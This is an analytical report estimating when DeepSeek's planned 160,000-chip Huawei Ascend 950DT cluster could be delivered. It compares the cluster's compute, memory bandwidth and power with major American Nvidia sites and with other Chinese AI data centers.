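Most of the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 are not 950DTs. Epoch's median for all models is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
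|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | Chinese and smuggled HBM | 320,000 | 0.505 | 162,000 |
| 950PR | Probably not true HBM | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Old stockpile and earlier smuggling | 430,000 | 0.79 | 339,000 |

The last row is Epoch's total minus the other two. For the 910C, which lacks FP8, Epoch compares 16-bit speeds instead.

The cluster, equivalent to 65,000 to 81,000 H100s, would take 7% to 9% of Huawei's 2026 output. The 9% figure is the like-for-like comparison because it uses the roadmap speed, as Epoch does.

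Nvidia's output is about 26 times Huawei's. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100e, or about 63,000 H100e a day. At that rate, Nvidia produces the whole cluster's computing power in a little over a day. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals that most favor Huawei, its output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

The cluster's memory bandwidth equals more than three days of Nvidia's production. Epoch estimates that the total bandwidth of Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese HBM is 1.4% of Nvidia's. This implies that Nvidia produces the bandwidth of about 56,000 H100s a day, while the whole cluster has the bandwidth of 191,000 H100s.

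### Other customers and exports

DeepSeek is competing with many other buyers. Xu told reporters at Huawei's September conference that supply, not demand, now limits Ascend sales, according to a transcript in 华尔街见闻's *华为徐直军* (2026). He also said Huawei was already deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards. He didn't name the chip, but if the cards are all 950DTs, that cluster would use 80% of the chips Epoch estimates for the year.

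At the same session, Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, predicted that China would have six or seven frontier AI labs within two years. In 芯智讯's *徐直军* (2026), another record of the session, he links these labs' training plans to clusters of roughly 200,000 cards. If each lab built one, together they would need 1.2 to 1.4 million chips. They could buy some from other Chinese designers, but not many from Nvidia. Nvidia's permitted sales of H200 chips to China brought in less than 1% of its data center revenue last quarter, according to 虎嗅网's report on the company's August results.

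Rising prices also suggest a shortage. The same article cites a Reuters report that price quotes for the 950DT rose 20% to 50% in two months, mainly because HBM became more expensive. *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Straits Times, reports a 60% increase, which Huawei blamed on tight component supply. The two reports may cover different customers or dates.

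Huawei responded to the shortage by putting Chinese customers first. It had been exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, but in September it dropped its plans for a broad overseas launch, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Xu said a few countries with a strong need would still get very small quantities. Dropping the launch helps DeepSeek only slightly, because exports were already small.

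Overseas customers can also rent Ascend 950 chips without importing them. Huawei's cloud division opened its Ascend 950 service to them on 30 November, two months after launching it in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The article doesn't specify whether the service uses the 950PR or the 950DT. If it uses the 950DT, it draws on the same supply as DeepSeek's order.

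### Whether the 950DT is on schedule

Huawei's roadmap listed the 950DT for the fourth quarter of 2026, and the chip seems to have arrived on time, at least in small numbers. A first cluster began operating in mid-November, and by 1 December DeepSeek was serving customers on 950DTs.

Volume deliveries are less certain. In September, Xu said that 950DT SuperPoDs were still in testing and that large-scale supply would begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei announced at the same conference that it had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes. 虎嗅网 attributes more than 1,000 of the deployed systems to the older 910C, so Huawei's total doesn't show that the 950DT has shipped in volume. No public report since then gives the number of 950DTs shipped.

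### Early, middle and late delivery

Output should be much higher in 2027 than in 2026. By the same straight-line method, about 385,000 of CXMT's wafers would become chips in 2027. Huawei's share of these wafers, plus XMC's output, would equal 80% of that total, or 308,000 wafers. At 2.5 chips per wafer, this is about 780,000 chips with 96 gigabytes each. Better yields would raise the number. This estimate is extrapolated from Epoch's inputs and is not Epoch's own forecast. It is consistent with Bloomberg's report, in which a person familiar with Huawei's capacity said that China might have several clusters of this size by the time DeepSeek's opens.

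The delivery time then depends on when volume supply begins, how many 950DTs Huawei makes and what share DeepSeek gets:

Months = 160,000 ÷ (950DTs made per month × DeepSeek's share)

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume supply begins | January 2027 | January 2027 | April 2027 |
| 950DTs made per year | 860,000 | 550,000 | 320,000 |
| DeepSeek's share | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Chips to DeepSeek per month | 17,900 | 9,200 | 5,300 |
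| Months to deliver the order | 9 | 17 | 30 |
| Last delivery | September 2027 | June 2028 | September 2029 |

The early case assumes that Huawei puts all its Chinese-made HBM into 950DTs and that smuggling adds another 80,000 chips a year. In that case, the chips would be ready before the building, since its earliest reported opening is at the end of 2027. DeepSeek could put them in leased space until the building opens.

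In the middle case, smuggling adds nothing and about 30% of the Chinese-made HBM goes into Huawei's next generation of chips. In the late case, volume supply slips by three months and 950DT output never rises above Epoch's 2026 estimate, either because CXMT's expansion stalls or because Huawei moves most of its memory to newer chips. 虎嗅网's *华为轮值董事长* (2026) reports that Xu expects the global shortage of AI chips to last until about 2029, and perhaps longer in China, which gives the late case some support.

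DeepSeek's share is the least certain input, since nobody outside the two companies knows what Huawei has promised. A share of 20% seems reasonable because DeepSeek has worked closely with Huawei on software and its success helps promote Ascend. An equal split among seven labs would give it 14%, even if cloud companies and government buyers got no chips. At that share, deliveries in the middle case would finish in January 2029 instead of June 2028.

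Bloomberg's sources said the order could take more than a year, and it does in all three cases, counting from the September 2026 report. The middle case seems the most likely because it allows for CXMT's planned growth without needing smuggled memory or an unusually large share for DeepSeek. Installation and testing would take some time after the last delivery, so mid-to-late 2028 is a sensible date for comparing the full cluster with its rivals, though part of it could be running months earlier.

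### If newer chips replace part of the order

The longer delivery takes, the less sense it makes to keep buying 950DTs. Huawei now plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne. That is earlier than in Epoch's table of Huawei's previous plans, which lists the first 960 SuperPoD for the fourth quarter of 2027. The Ascend 970 follows in 2028, with 288 gigabytes of memory and 14.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). In the middle case, DeepSeek would still be waiting for more than half of its 950DTs when the 960PR came out.

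The effect on the cluster depends on whether DeepSeek keeps the number of chips or the amount of compute. The next generation's target is 2 petaFLOP/s per chip in FP8, about 2.2 times the cabinet figure for the 950DT. If DeepSeek replaced half the order one for one, the total would rise by 59%:

80,000 × 0.919 + 80,000 × 2 = 233,500 petaFLOP/s, or about 118,000 H100e

If DeepSeek instead kept the total at 147 exaFLOP/s, about 37,000 newer chips could replace the last 80,000 950DTs. The cluster would then have about 117,000 chips, which a news report might describe as a cut even though the compute hadn't changed. Both results assume the newer chips meet their performance target, but the 950DTs in Huawei's cabinets were 8% slower than their own target. The power estimates for the 950DT also wouldn't apply to the newer chips.

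Measuring in H100e would probably understate the improvement for inference. Somala and Bye (2026) report in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's revised roadmap aims for a sevenfold gain over two generations. The roadmap concentrates on the shorter number formats, so the cluster's FP4 speed could grow faster than its H100e rating.

Newer chips wouldn't necessarily arrive any sooner, because they need HBM too. If a 960DT had 192 gigabytes, it would use as much memory as two 950DTs of the likelier version and provide slightly more compute than the two combined. DeepSeek would need fewer cabinets, but as long as memory supply remained the limit, it would wait almost as long for the same total compute.

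## Comparing the cluster with the largest Nvidia-based sites in the United States

The cluster would have about 5% of the 8-bit compute of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center in late November 2026. It would have about 14% of the memory bandwidth and 27% as many chips. But DeepSeek probably can't finish the cluster before mid-2028, and by then the largest American site should have more than 50 times the cluster's compute.

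### Choosing comparable sites

The most useful comparison is with sites that run on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, because one set of chip specifications covers all of them. Four of the five largest sites by compute on Epoch AI's list use these chips. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Oracle owns the chips at Stargate Abilene in Texas, and OpenAI uses them. Meta has Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio, and Microsoft has Fairwater Atlanta in Fayetteville, Georgia.

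| | Chips | H100e | IT power, megawatts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | about 584,000 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | Late November 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | about 403,000 | 1,019,000 | 824 | 1 November 2026 |
| Prometheus | about 305,000 | 770,000 | 676 | 30 November 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | about 304,000 | 769,000 | 636 | 14 June 2026 |
| DeepSeek's planned cluster | 160,000 | 74,000 | 285 | Mid-2028 |

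The dates for Abilene and the two smaller sites come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Meta Prometheus* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. The chip counts for the American sites are their H100e figures divided by 2.53, Epoch's rating for one Blackwell chip. Epoch gives the B200 and the newer B300 the same rating, which corresponds to 5 petaFLOP/s in FP8, or 5.4 times the speed of a 950DT in Huawei's cabinet.

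Abilene provides a check on this method. Epoch AI lists 302,400 B300s there, which leaves about 101,000 B200s. Epoch thinks the first building holds 50,000, so two buildings of that size would account for the B200s.

Microsoft also has a Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Epoch's mid-2026 data put it at 450,000 H100e in April, and it was still too small for the top five in late November. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the two Fairwater sites as a single "AI superfactory" with a direct connection between them. On those figures, the two sites have about 1.2 million H100e combined, and DeepSeek's cluster would have 6% of that. Epoch counts them separately because it normally treats buildings as one data center only if they are within about 10 kilometers of each other.

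The fifth site on Epoch's list is Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. It has 818,000 H100e and 1,037 megawatts of IT power, more power than any of the Nvidia sites except Colossus 2. But Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, and Google uses its own TPUs. These chips have a different balance of arithmetic and memory bandwidth, so estimates based on Blackwell specifications would be wrong for every measure except H100e and power. DeepSeek's cluster would have 9% of New Carlisle's compute and need 27% of its power.

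### Two figures for Colossus 2

Epoch has published two recent sizes for Colossus 2, and the later one is about a third larger. The older entry, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, gives 1,112,000 H100e and 946 megawatts for June 2026. It is unusually well documented, because SpaceX disclosed chip counts and power in its S-1, the filing that a company makes before selling shares to the American public. SpaceX described 110,000 GB200 processors with 210 megawatts, 110,000 GB300s with 220 megawatts, and at least 220,000 more GB300s with over 400 megawatts. Epoch takes these as server power and adds its usual 14% for networking and storage:

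(210 + 220 + 400) × 1.14 = 946 megawatts

The estimate for DeepSeek's cluster uses the same 14% allowance, so an error in it would mostly cancel out in the comparison, unless the allowance should be larger for Huawei's network.

The November entry adds 363,000 H100e and 300 megawatts. If the additions are Blackwells, that is about 144,000 chips at 2.1 kilowatts each. The three earlier batches average between 2.07 and 2.28 kilowatts per chip, so the increase looks like more of the same hardware. The calculations below therefore use the November entry, but June's figures are also included because they are based on disclosed chip counts.

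The name "GB200" is ambiguous because, as Epoch AI warns, Nvidia also uses it for a module with two B200s. In that case, 110,000 GB200s would be 220,000 chips. The power figure makes this very unlikely, since SpaceX's 210 megawatts comes to 1.9 kilowatts per GB200, less than the 2.17 kilowatts that Shan and colleagues give for a single B200 with its cooling. An estimate of 2.2 million H100e for Colossus 2 in June probably comes from counting every processor twice.

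### The cluster's share of Colossus 2

| Measure | Cluster | Colossus 2, June 2026 | Colossus 2, November 2026 | Cluster's share, June | Cluster's share, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 160,000 | 440,000 | 584,000 | 36% | 27% |
| IT power, megawatts | 285 | 946 | 1,246 | 30% | 23% |
| Memory bandwidth, petabytes per second | 640 | 3,520 | 4,670 | 18% | 14% |
| 8-bit compute, H100e | 74,000 | 1,112,000 | 1,475,000 | 6.7% | 5.0% |
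| FP4 compute, exaFLOP/s | 285 | 5,560 | 7,500 | 5.1% | 3.8% |

Chip count is the measure most favorable to DeepSeek, and the least informative. Its planned cluster would have more than a quarter as many chips as Colossus 2 (160,000 against 584,000) but a twentieth of the arithmetic speed.

Using the server figures for the 950DT instead of the cabinet figures changes the 8-bit share to 4.4%, and using the roadmap figures changes it to 5.5%. The cluster would have 7.3% of Abilene's 8-bit compute and about 10% of the compute at Prometheus or Fairwater Atlanta.

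In FP4 the gap is wider. Nvidia made the B300 faster than the B200 in this format without raising its FP8 speed. Epoch AI gives the B300's peak as 13.5 petaFLOP/s. The B200 in a GB200 should reach about 10, twice its FP8 rate. If all of the newest chips at Colossus 2 are B300s, its total is:

110,000 × 10 + 474,000 × 13.5 = about 7.5 million petaFLOP/s

All of these rates exclude sparsity.

The 950DT comes closest to Nvidia's Blackwell chips in memory bandwidth. A Blackwell chip reads its memory at 8 terabytes per second, only twice as fast as the 950DT. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch assumes, the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar. However, the reported quote for the 950DT in September was at least 250,000 yuan, or about $35,000 at 7 yuan to the dollar. At that price, the 950DT provides less bandwidth per dollar than the B300, which provides 1.75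 times as much.

DeepSeek reportedly wants the chips for serving users, which none of these ratios measures. Its December charts are better evidence. In them, the 950DT runs at 37% of the B200's speed for prefill and 47% for decode at 64 answers per card. At those speeds, the cluster would do the work of 59,000 to 75,000 B200s, or 10% to 13% of the number of chips at Colossus 2. That share is probably a little too high, because most of the chips at Colossus 2 are B300s. Still, for serving users, the cluster is better described as about a tenth of Colossus 2 than as a twentieth.

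### Compute per megawatt

The four Nvidia-based sites get more than four times as much 8-bit compute from each megawatt as the cluster would, and New Carlisle gets about three times as much:

| | H100e per megawatt of IT power |
|---|---|
| Cluster, air-cooled servers | 197 |
| Cluster, cabinets | 261 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon's chips) | 789 |
| Prometheus | 1,139 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,184 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 1,209 |
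| Stargate Abilene | 1,237 |

The differences among the four Nvidia sites are too small to mean much, given the uncertainty in Epoch's power estimates. The gap between those sites and the cluster is real and comes from the chips. Including each chip's share of server and network power, a 950DT needs 1.78 kilowatts and a Blackwell at Colossus 2 needs 2.13. The Blackwell uses only 20% more power but does 5.4 times as much FP8 arithmetic.

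Blackwell is faster partly because it has more silicon. Each of its two compute dies is around 850 square millimeters, close to the largest that chipmakers can print, while the 950DT's two are about 400 each. The extra area accounts for about a twofold difference in speed. Most of the rest of the gap presumably comes from Blackwell's denser transistors, which also use less energy per operation, and from the design of its matrix units.

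The cluster has 2.2 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth per megawatt and Colossus 2 has 3.7, a much smaller difference than in H100e per megawatt. A Chinese operator whose workloads are limited mainly by memory bandwidth therefore needs less extra electricity than you would expect from the H100e figures.

The cluster's 285 megawatts would support about 337,000 H100e if it used Blackwells instead of 950DTs. Matching Colossus 2's present 8-bit compute with 950DTs would take about 3.2 million chips and 5.7 gigawatts of IT power. The electricity would probably be easier to obtain than the chips, which Huawei would need ten years to make at the rate Epoch estimates for 2026.

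Comparing part of DeepSeek's site with the whole of the other sites is also a little unfair. If the reported gigawatt at Ulanqab is all IT power and DeepSeek eventually fills it with 950DTs, the site would have about 261,000 H100e, or 18% of Colossus 2's compute, with 80% of its power. If the gigawatt includes cooling, the site's share of Colossus 2's compute falls to between 13% and 15%.

### Comparing sites at the same date

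In August 2024, the cluster would have been about as large as any single AI site in the world. Epoch AI's list of record holders starts that month with Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, at 80,000 H100e. The first Colossus overtook it on 2 September with 100,000. If DeepSeek's last chips arrive in June 2028, the cluster will reach this size nearly four years after August 2024. The delay is somewhat shorter when measured by bandwidth, because the cluster then equals 191,000 H100s, and the first Colossus reached 200,000 H100e in February 2025.

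The record has doubled about every seven months since then, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. That rate comes from only ten record holders. When Epoch varied their sizes and dates at random to allow for error, most of the results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had earlier found a doubling time of nine months for the leading systems, or 2.5 times a year, which is within that range. Starting from 100,000 H100e in September 2024, the two rates give these records for January 2028, 40 months later:

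Doubling every seven months: 100,000 × 2^(40/7) = about 5.2 million H100e

Doubling every nine months: 100,000 × 2^(40/9) = about 2.2 million H100e

Epoch AI's projections for individual sites are more useful than either trend because they include only sites where construction has started. Meta's site in Holly Ridge, Louisiana, should open about five months before DeepSeek's last chips arrive in the middle case. *Meta Hyperion* projects 4.1 million H100e there in January 2028. Two more sites, both for OpenAI, should follow late that year, one in New Mexico (*OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*) and one in Shackelford County, Texas (*OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*).

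| Site | Projected date | Projected H100e | Cluster's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2027 | 1,824,000 | 4.1% |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | Late 2027 | 2,251,000 | 3.3% |
| Meta Hyperion | January 2028 | 4,143,000 | 1.8% |
| Prometheus | July 2028 | 1,164,000 | 6.4% |
| Stargate Shackelford County | Late 2028 | 4,200,000 | 1.8% |
| Stargate New Mexico | Late 2028 | 5,104,000 | 1.5% |

The cluster's compute as a share of the largest site's depends heavily on when Huawei delivers the chips. In the early case, with the last chips arriving in September 2027, Colossus 2 would probably still be the largest site, and the cluster would have about 4% of its compute. In the middle case, the cluster would have 1.8% of Hyperion's compute. In the late case, with the last chips arriving in September 2029, it would have at most 1.5% of the largest site's compute if the New Mexico site opens on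 time. Replacing half of the 950DTs one for one with Huawei's next-generation chips would raise the share in the middle case to only 2.8%.

Training runs are growing too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from November 2025, calculated that if existing trends held, the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e, about 34 times the cluster's compute.

Newer chips explain much of the growth. Hyperion's projection works out to about 2,540 H100e per megawatt, more than twice the figure for the Blackwell sites and almost ten times the cluster's. Its chips would have to be newer than Blackwell, and the likely candidate is Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Epoch's projection for Cedar Rapids, which combines 202,000 B300s with 196,800 Rubins, implies a rating for one Rubin:

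(2,251,000 − 202,000 × 2.53) ÷ 196,800 = about 8.8 H100e

By that rating, one Rubin has the 8-bit compute of 19 950DTs, and about 8,400 Rubins would equal all 160,000 of DeepSeek's chips.

### How far the American figures could move

Epoch often revises its projections, sometimes by a lot. In mid-2026 it expected Cedar Rapids, in Iowa, to have 990,000 H100e by mid-November and 3.5 million a year later. On 30 October it cut the final projection from 3.67 million to 2.25 million. The site was not among the five largest in late November, so the first phase was evidently late or smaller than expected. Epoch raised its projection for Hyperion from 3.7 million to 4.1 million.

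Estimates for past months also change. Epoch's mid-2026 data put Prometheus at 760,000 H100e in late May, a record at the time, but its October entry gives only 419,000 for the same month. Meta houses many of the chips there in weatherproof tents. An infrared drone video from 31 August showed heat coming from the roofs of only four tents in one group of six, and other tents looked finished but had no power supply yet. Satellite images can show how much equipment a building could cool, but a finished building may still be idle.

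If Hyperion were a year late, Cedar Rapids might be the largest Nvidia site in mid-2028, and DeepSeek's cluster would have 3.3% of Cedar Rapids's compute. Fairwater Wisconsin could well be larger than Cedar Rapids. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that Fairwater will have 2,263 megawatts of IT power by the second quarter of 2028, which would be 2.7 million H100e even at Colossus 2's present efficiency. So no single project has to be on time for the largest site to have at least 2 million H100e when DeepSeek finishes its cluster.

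The projections could also be too low, especially for SpaceX. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that the company has raised its 2027 target from 10 gigawatts to about 13. They had found 3.6 gigawatts under construction and a total of over 9 gigawatts that they thought SpaceX could use. The total covers several sites, so it doesn't show how large the largest one will be.

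According to TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, Musk wrote on 6 December 2026 that Colossus 2's IT power capacity would double in about 30 days, which would bring it to roughly 2.5 gigawatts. Epoch's August entry projected only 1.5 gigawatts by late February 2027. Filling the extra capacity with Blackwells would take about 585,000 chips, more than Nvidia makes in an average month by Epoch's 2026 estimate. SpaceX could have stockpiled chips, or Musk may mean that the power will be ready before the chips are. If the site's compute also doubled, the cluster's share would fall to 2.5%.

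Epoch's usual error range for IT power, a factor of 1.4 in 80% of cases, would put Colossus 2 between 890 and 1,740 megawatts, though SpaceX's disclosures should make the real uncertainty smaller. Oracle has confirmed 618 megawatts for the first six of eight buildings at Abilene, exactly matching Epoch's figure of 103 megawatts per building. Epoch uses a narrower factor of 1.3 for the compute of record-size sites. With that range for Colossus 2 and the full range of 65,000 to 81,000 H100e for the cluster, the cluster would have between 3.4% and 7.1% of Colossus 2's compute.

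## Comparing the cluster with other Chinese AI clusters

If all 160,000 chips were running today, the cluster would rank third among known Chinese AI sites by 8-bit compute and second by memory bandwidth. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's description of the planned cluster as "among the largest known clusters of Huawei AI chips", which is fair for 2026. But DeepSeek probably won't have all the chips until about mid-2028, and by then several other sites with Huawei chips should be well ahead.

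### The largest known sites

| Site | H100e | IT power, megawatts | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin, Ulanqab | 123,000 | 221 | about 162,000 910Cs |
| Huawei Horinger, near Hohhot | 81,000 | 170 | 104,700 910Cs and 7,700 910Bs |
| DeepSeek's planned cluster | 74,000 | 285 | 160,000 950DTs |
| Huawei Wuhu | 53,000 | 197 | 83,600 H20s, 33,300 910Bs, 33,100 950PRs and 22,800 910Cs |
| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | 48,000 | 118 | – |
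| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei province | 32,000 | 169 | 213,200 H20s |

The numbers for the five existing sites are Epoch AI's estimates, not disclosures by the owners. Epoch works mainly from satellite images, and Horinger best illustrates its method. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) excludes the campus's North zone because the buildings there have too few cooling towers for AI servers. It estimates an IT power capacity of 286 megawatts from the cooling units on four other buildings. Epoch AI then allows for empty racks, using a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for the area. This gives 217 megawatts, almost exactly the 216 that Epoch lists for the four buildings together.

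Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026. In one image, the cooling fans have colored "ghosts", which means they were turning when the satellite passed over. The fourth should open in late December and raise the site's compute to 104,000 H100e.

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside Horinger's buildings, so Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei filled each one with the chips it had been selling about four months earlier, mostly 910Cs. Their 90% interval for Horinger's 81,000 H100e is 36,000 to 141,000. DeepSeek's cluster ranks third, behind Horinger, but its 74,000 H100e is well inside that interval, so it is nearly as likely to be larger than Horinger as smaller. Cottier and Bye also put Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2, based on the American site's size in June. Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100e in late November, which makes Horinger 5.5% of its size and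 DeepSeek's cluster 5.0%.

VNET, a Chinese data center landlord, opened four buildings at its Bayin campus between July and December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. Epoch lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the possible owner and user of the chips, but labels this speculative. Renting from a landlord would be typical of ByteDance. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data center capacity and rents nearly all of it.

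The chip count in the table comes from dividing VNET's compute by Cottier and Bye's rating for one 910C:

123,000 ÷ 0.76 = about 162,000 chips

VNET Bayin and DeepSeek's cluster are therefore tied on chip count, even though VNET has two-thirds more 8-bit compute. The estimate for VNET may be a little high. Horinger's newest building has 40,000 H100e and uses 83 megawatts. At that rate, VNET's 221 megawatts would support about 107,000 H100e, or 140,000 chips. If the error is proportionally as large as at Horinger, VNET's true figure could be from 55,000 to 214,000 H100e.

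The type of chip matters even more. On 6 November Epoch AI cut its estimate of the compute at Huawei's Wuhu campus from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its estimate of the power barely changed, from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch had assumed the site held only 910Cs, but now thinks nearly half the chips are Nvidia's weaker H20s.

Alibaba's Zhangbei site has about the same IT power as Horinger but only 40% of its estimated compute, or about 32,000 H100e, because Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*, last updated in July 2026, also assumes H20s. With Horinger's ratio of compute to power, Zhangbei would have about 81,000 H100e, so an estimate far above 32,000 is probably based on a different chip. If VNET Bayin used H20s, its 221 megawatts would support only about 42,000 H100e.

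### Why the older 910C has the higher rating

The 910C was Huawei's best AI chip in 2025. It counts as 0.76 H100e, while its successor, the 950DT, counts as 0.41 to 0.51. This looks like a mistake, but it follows from the chips' specifications:

| | 910C | 950DT, cabinet figures |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed | 1.50 petaOP/s, integers | 0.919 petaFLOP/s, floating point |
| H100e | 0.76 | 0.464 |
| BF16, petaFLOP/s | 0.78 | 0.486 |
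| FP4, petaFLOP/s | no FP4 mode | 1.783 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.2 | 4 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 128 | 96 |
| Compute dies, square millimeters | 2 × 665 | 2 × 400 |

The BF16 figure for the 910C comes from SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, which gives 300 petaFLOP/s for a system of 384 chips. Tom's Hardware lists up to 0.8 petaFLOP/s per chip, along with the memory figures.

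Smaller dies explain nearly all of the drop. The 950DT has 60% as much compute silicon as the 910C (800 square millimeters against 1,330) and 62% of its BF16 speed, so speed per square millimeter is about the same. With all 36 cores switched on, the speed would be 70% of the 910C's, so the design improved somewhat. Epoch AI notes that many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, whereas Huawei now depends much more on SMIC.

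The two 8-bit ratings also measure different kinds of arithmetic, INT8 and FP8, but H100e counts them the same way. INT8 values are evenly spaced integers, while FP8 values are close together near zero and further apart elsewhere. FP8 can therefore handle very small and very large numbers in the same calculation, which is useful in training.

The difference matters for DeepSeek because it trains its models in FP8. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek has run them on 910Cs by converting them to INT8. This conversion is practical for inference, but it adds a step and can reduce accuracy somewhat. To run the same calculation in floating point, a 910C has to use a 16-bit format, at 0.78 petaFLOP/s. The 950DT can use FP8 at 0.919 petaFLOP/s, which is 18% faster. It also supports FP4, the format of most of V4-Pro's weights, and has 25% more memory bandwidth than the 910C. However, it has a quarter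 less memory, unless Huawei supplies the 144-gigabyte version.

The 910C's rating on paper may also overstate its performance. DeepSeek found that the chip delivers 60% of an H100's performance, which would make VNET Bayin equivalent to about 97,000 H100s, not 123,000.

Cunningham estimates that the 910C uses about three times as much energy per token as the 950DT, which is probably too much. In the same article, 16,000 older chips draw about 23 megawatts, or 1.44 kilowatts each, compared with 1.56 kilowatts for a 950DT in Huawei's cabinet. The newer chip would therefore have to produce more than three times as many tokens per second to use a third of the energy per token. A 25% gain in bandwidth isn't enough for that, though FP4 and better software would help.

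### Ranking the sites by other measures

VNET's lead disappears in FP8 and in memory bandwidth, the measures that matter most for DeepSeek's plans:

| Site | H100e | BF16, exaFLOP/s | FP8, or BF16 on chips without it, exaFLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, petabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin | 123,000 | 126 | 126 | 518 |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 85 | 85 | 347 |
| DeepSeek's planned cluster | 74,000 | 78 | 147 | 640 |
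| Huawei Wuhu | 53,000 | 59 | 86 | 514 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 32,000 | 32 | 63 | 853 |

Each entry is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of one chip. For VNET Bayin, 162,000 × 0.78 petaFLOP/s gives 126 exaFLOP/s, and 162,000 × 3.2 terabytes per second gives 518 petabytes per second. The table omits Envision Galaxy because this calculation requires knowing which chips it uses.

The table's figures for the other chips rest on a few assumptions. A 910B counts as half a 910C, because the 910C is essentially two 910B processors in one package. The 950PR has the same arithmetic speed as the cabinet's 950DT and a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second. An H20 runs BF16 at half its FP8 speed. Its bandwidth of about 4 terabytes per second is inferred from ChoZan's *Huawei AI Chips*, which puts the 910C's bandwidth at about 80% of the H20's. The count of H20s at Zhangbei comes from Globaia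 (2026), which republishes Epoch's data.

The order is the same in BF16, and VNET Bayin is still 1.6 times as large as DeepSeek's cluster. In FP8, DeepSeek's cluster ranks first, 17% ahead of VNET Bayin. When the sites are ranked by memory bandwidth, the order nearly reverses. Zhangbei goes from last to first because an H20 has very low arithmetic speed but as much bandwidth as a 950DT. DeepSeek's cluster ranks second overall and first among sites that use mainly Huawei chips.

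Of these measures, bandwidth is the best for decode and FP8 speed is the best for prefill. If the cluster existed now, it would therefore probably be the most capable Huawei installation on the list for running DeepSeek's models, although its lead over VNET Bayin is smaller than the uncertainty in VNET's chip count.

Epoch's total for Wuhu implies an unusually low rating for the 910B. Subtracting the other chips leaves about 6,400 H100e for 33,300 units of the 910B, or 0.19 each, a quarter of the 910C's rating. Epoch may be using the 910B's 16-bit speed. Counting each 910B as half a 910C would raise Wuhu's total to about 59,000 H100e, which is still below DeepSeek's cluster.

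### How the ranking changes by 2028

Epoch expects VNET Bayin to reach 388,000 H100e and 700 megawatts by September 2027. That would be more than five times the DeepSeek cluster's compute, but Epoch seems to assume that VNET can keep buying 910Cs. VNET would need about 349,000 more, or 81% of the 430,000 that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign memory used in those chips to be gone after 2026.

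If VNET filled the extra 479 megawatts with 950DTs instead, the total would be lower:

479,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.78 = about 269,000 chips

269,000 × 0.464 + 123,000 = about 248,000 H100e

This is still more than three times the size of DeepSeek's cluster. But Huawei would struggle to supply 269,000 950DTs to VNET while also filling DeepSeek's order, so some of the space might stay empty or go to other chips.

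Huawei is also expanding its own sites. Epoch projects 141,000 H100e at Horinger by February 2028, when a building with 75,600 950DTs should open. It projects 151,000 H100e at Wuhu, where the chips would include 201,400 950PRs and 26,000 950DTs. The roughly 102,000 950DTs for these two sites would come from the same production as DeepSeek's, so Huawei would have to decide how many to keep for itself.

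| Site | Projected H100e | Projected memory bandwidth, petabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin, new buildings with 910Cs | 388,000 | 1,630 |
| VNET Bayin, new buildings with 950DTs | 248,000 | 1,590 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 151,000 | 890 |
| Huawei Horinger | 141,000 | 745 |
| DeepSeek's planned cluster | 74,000 | 640 |

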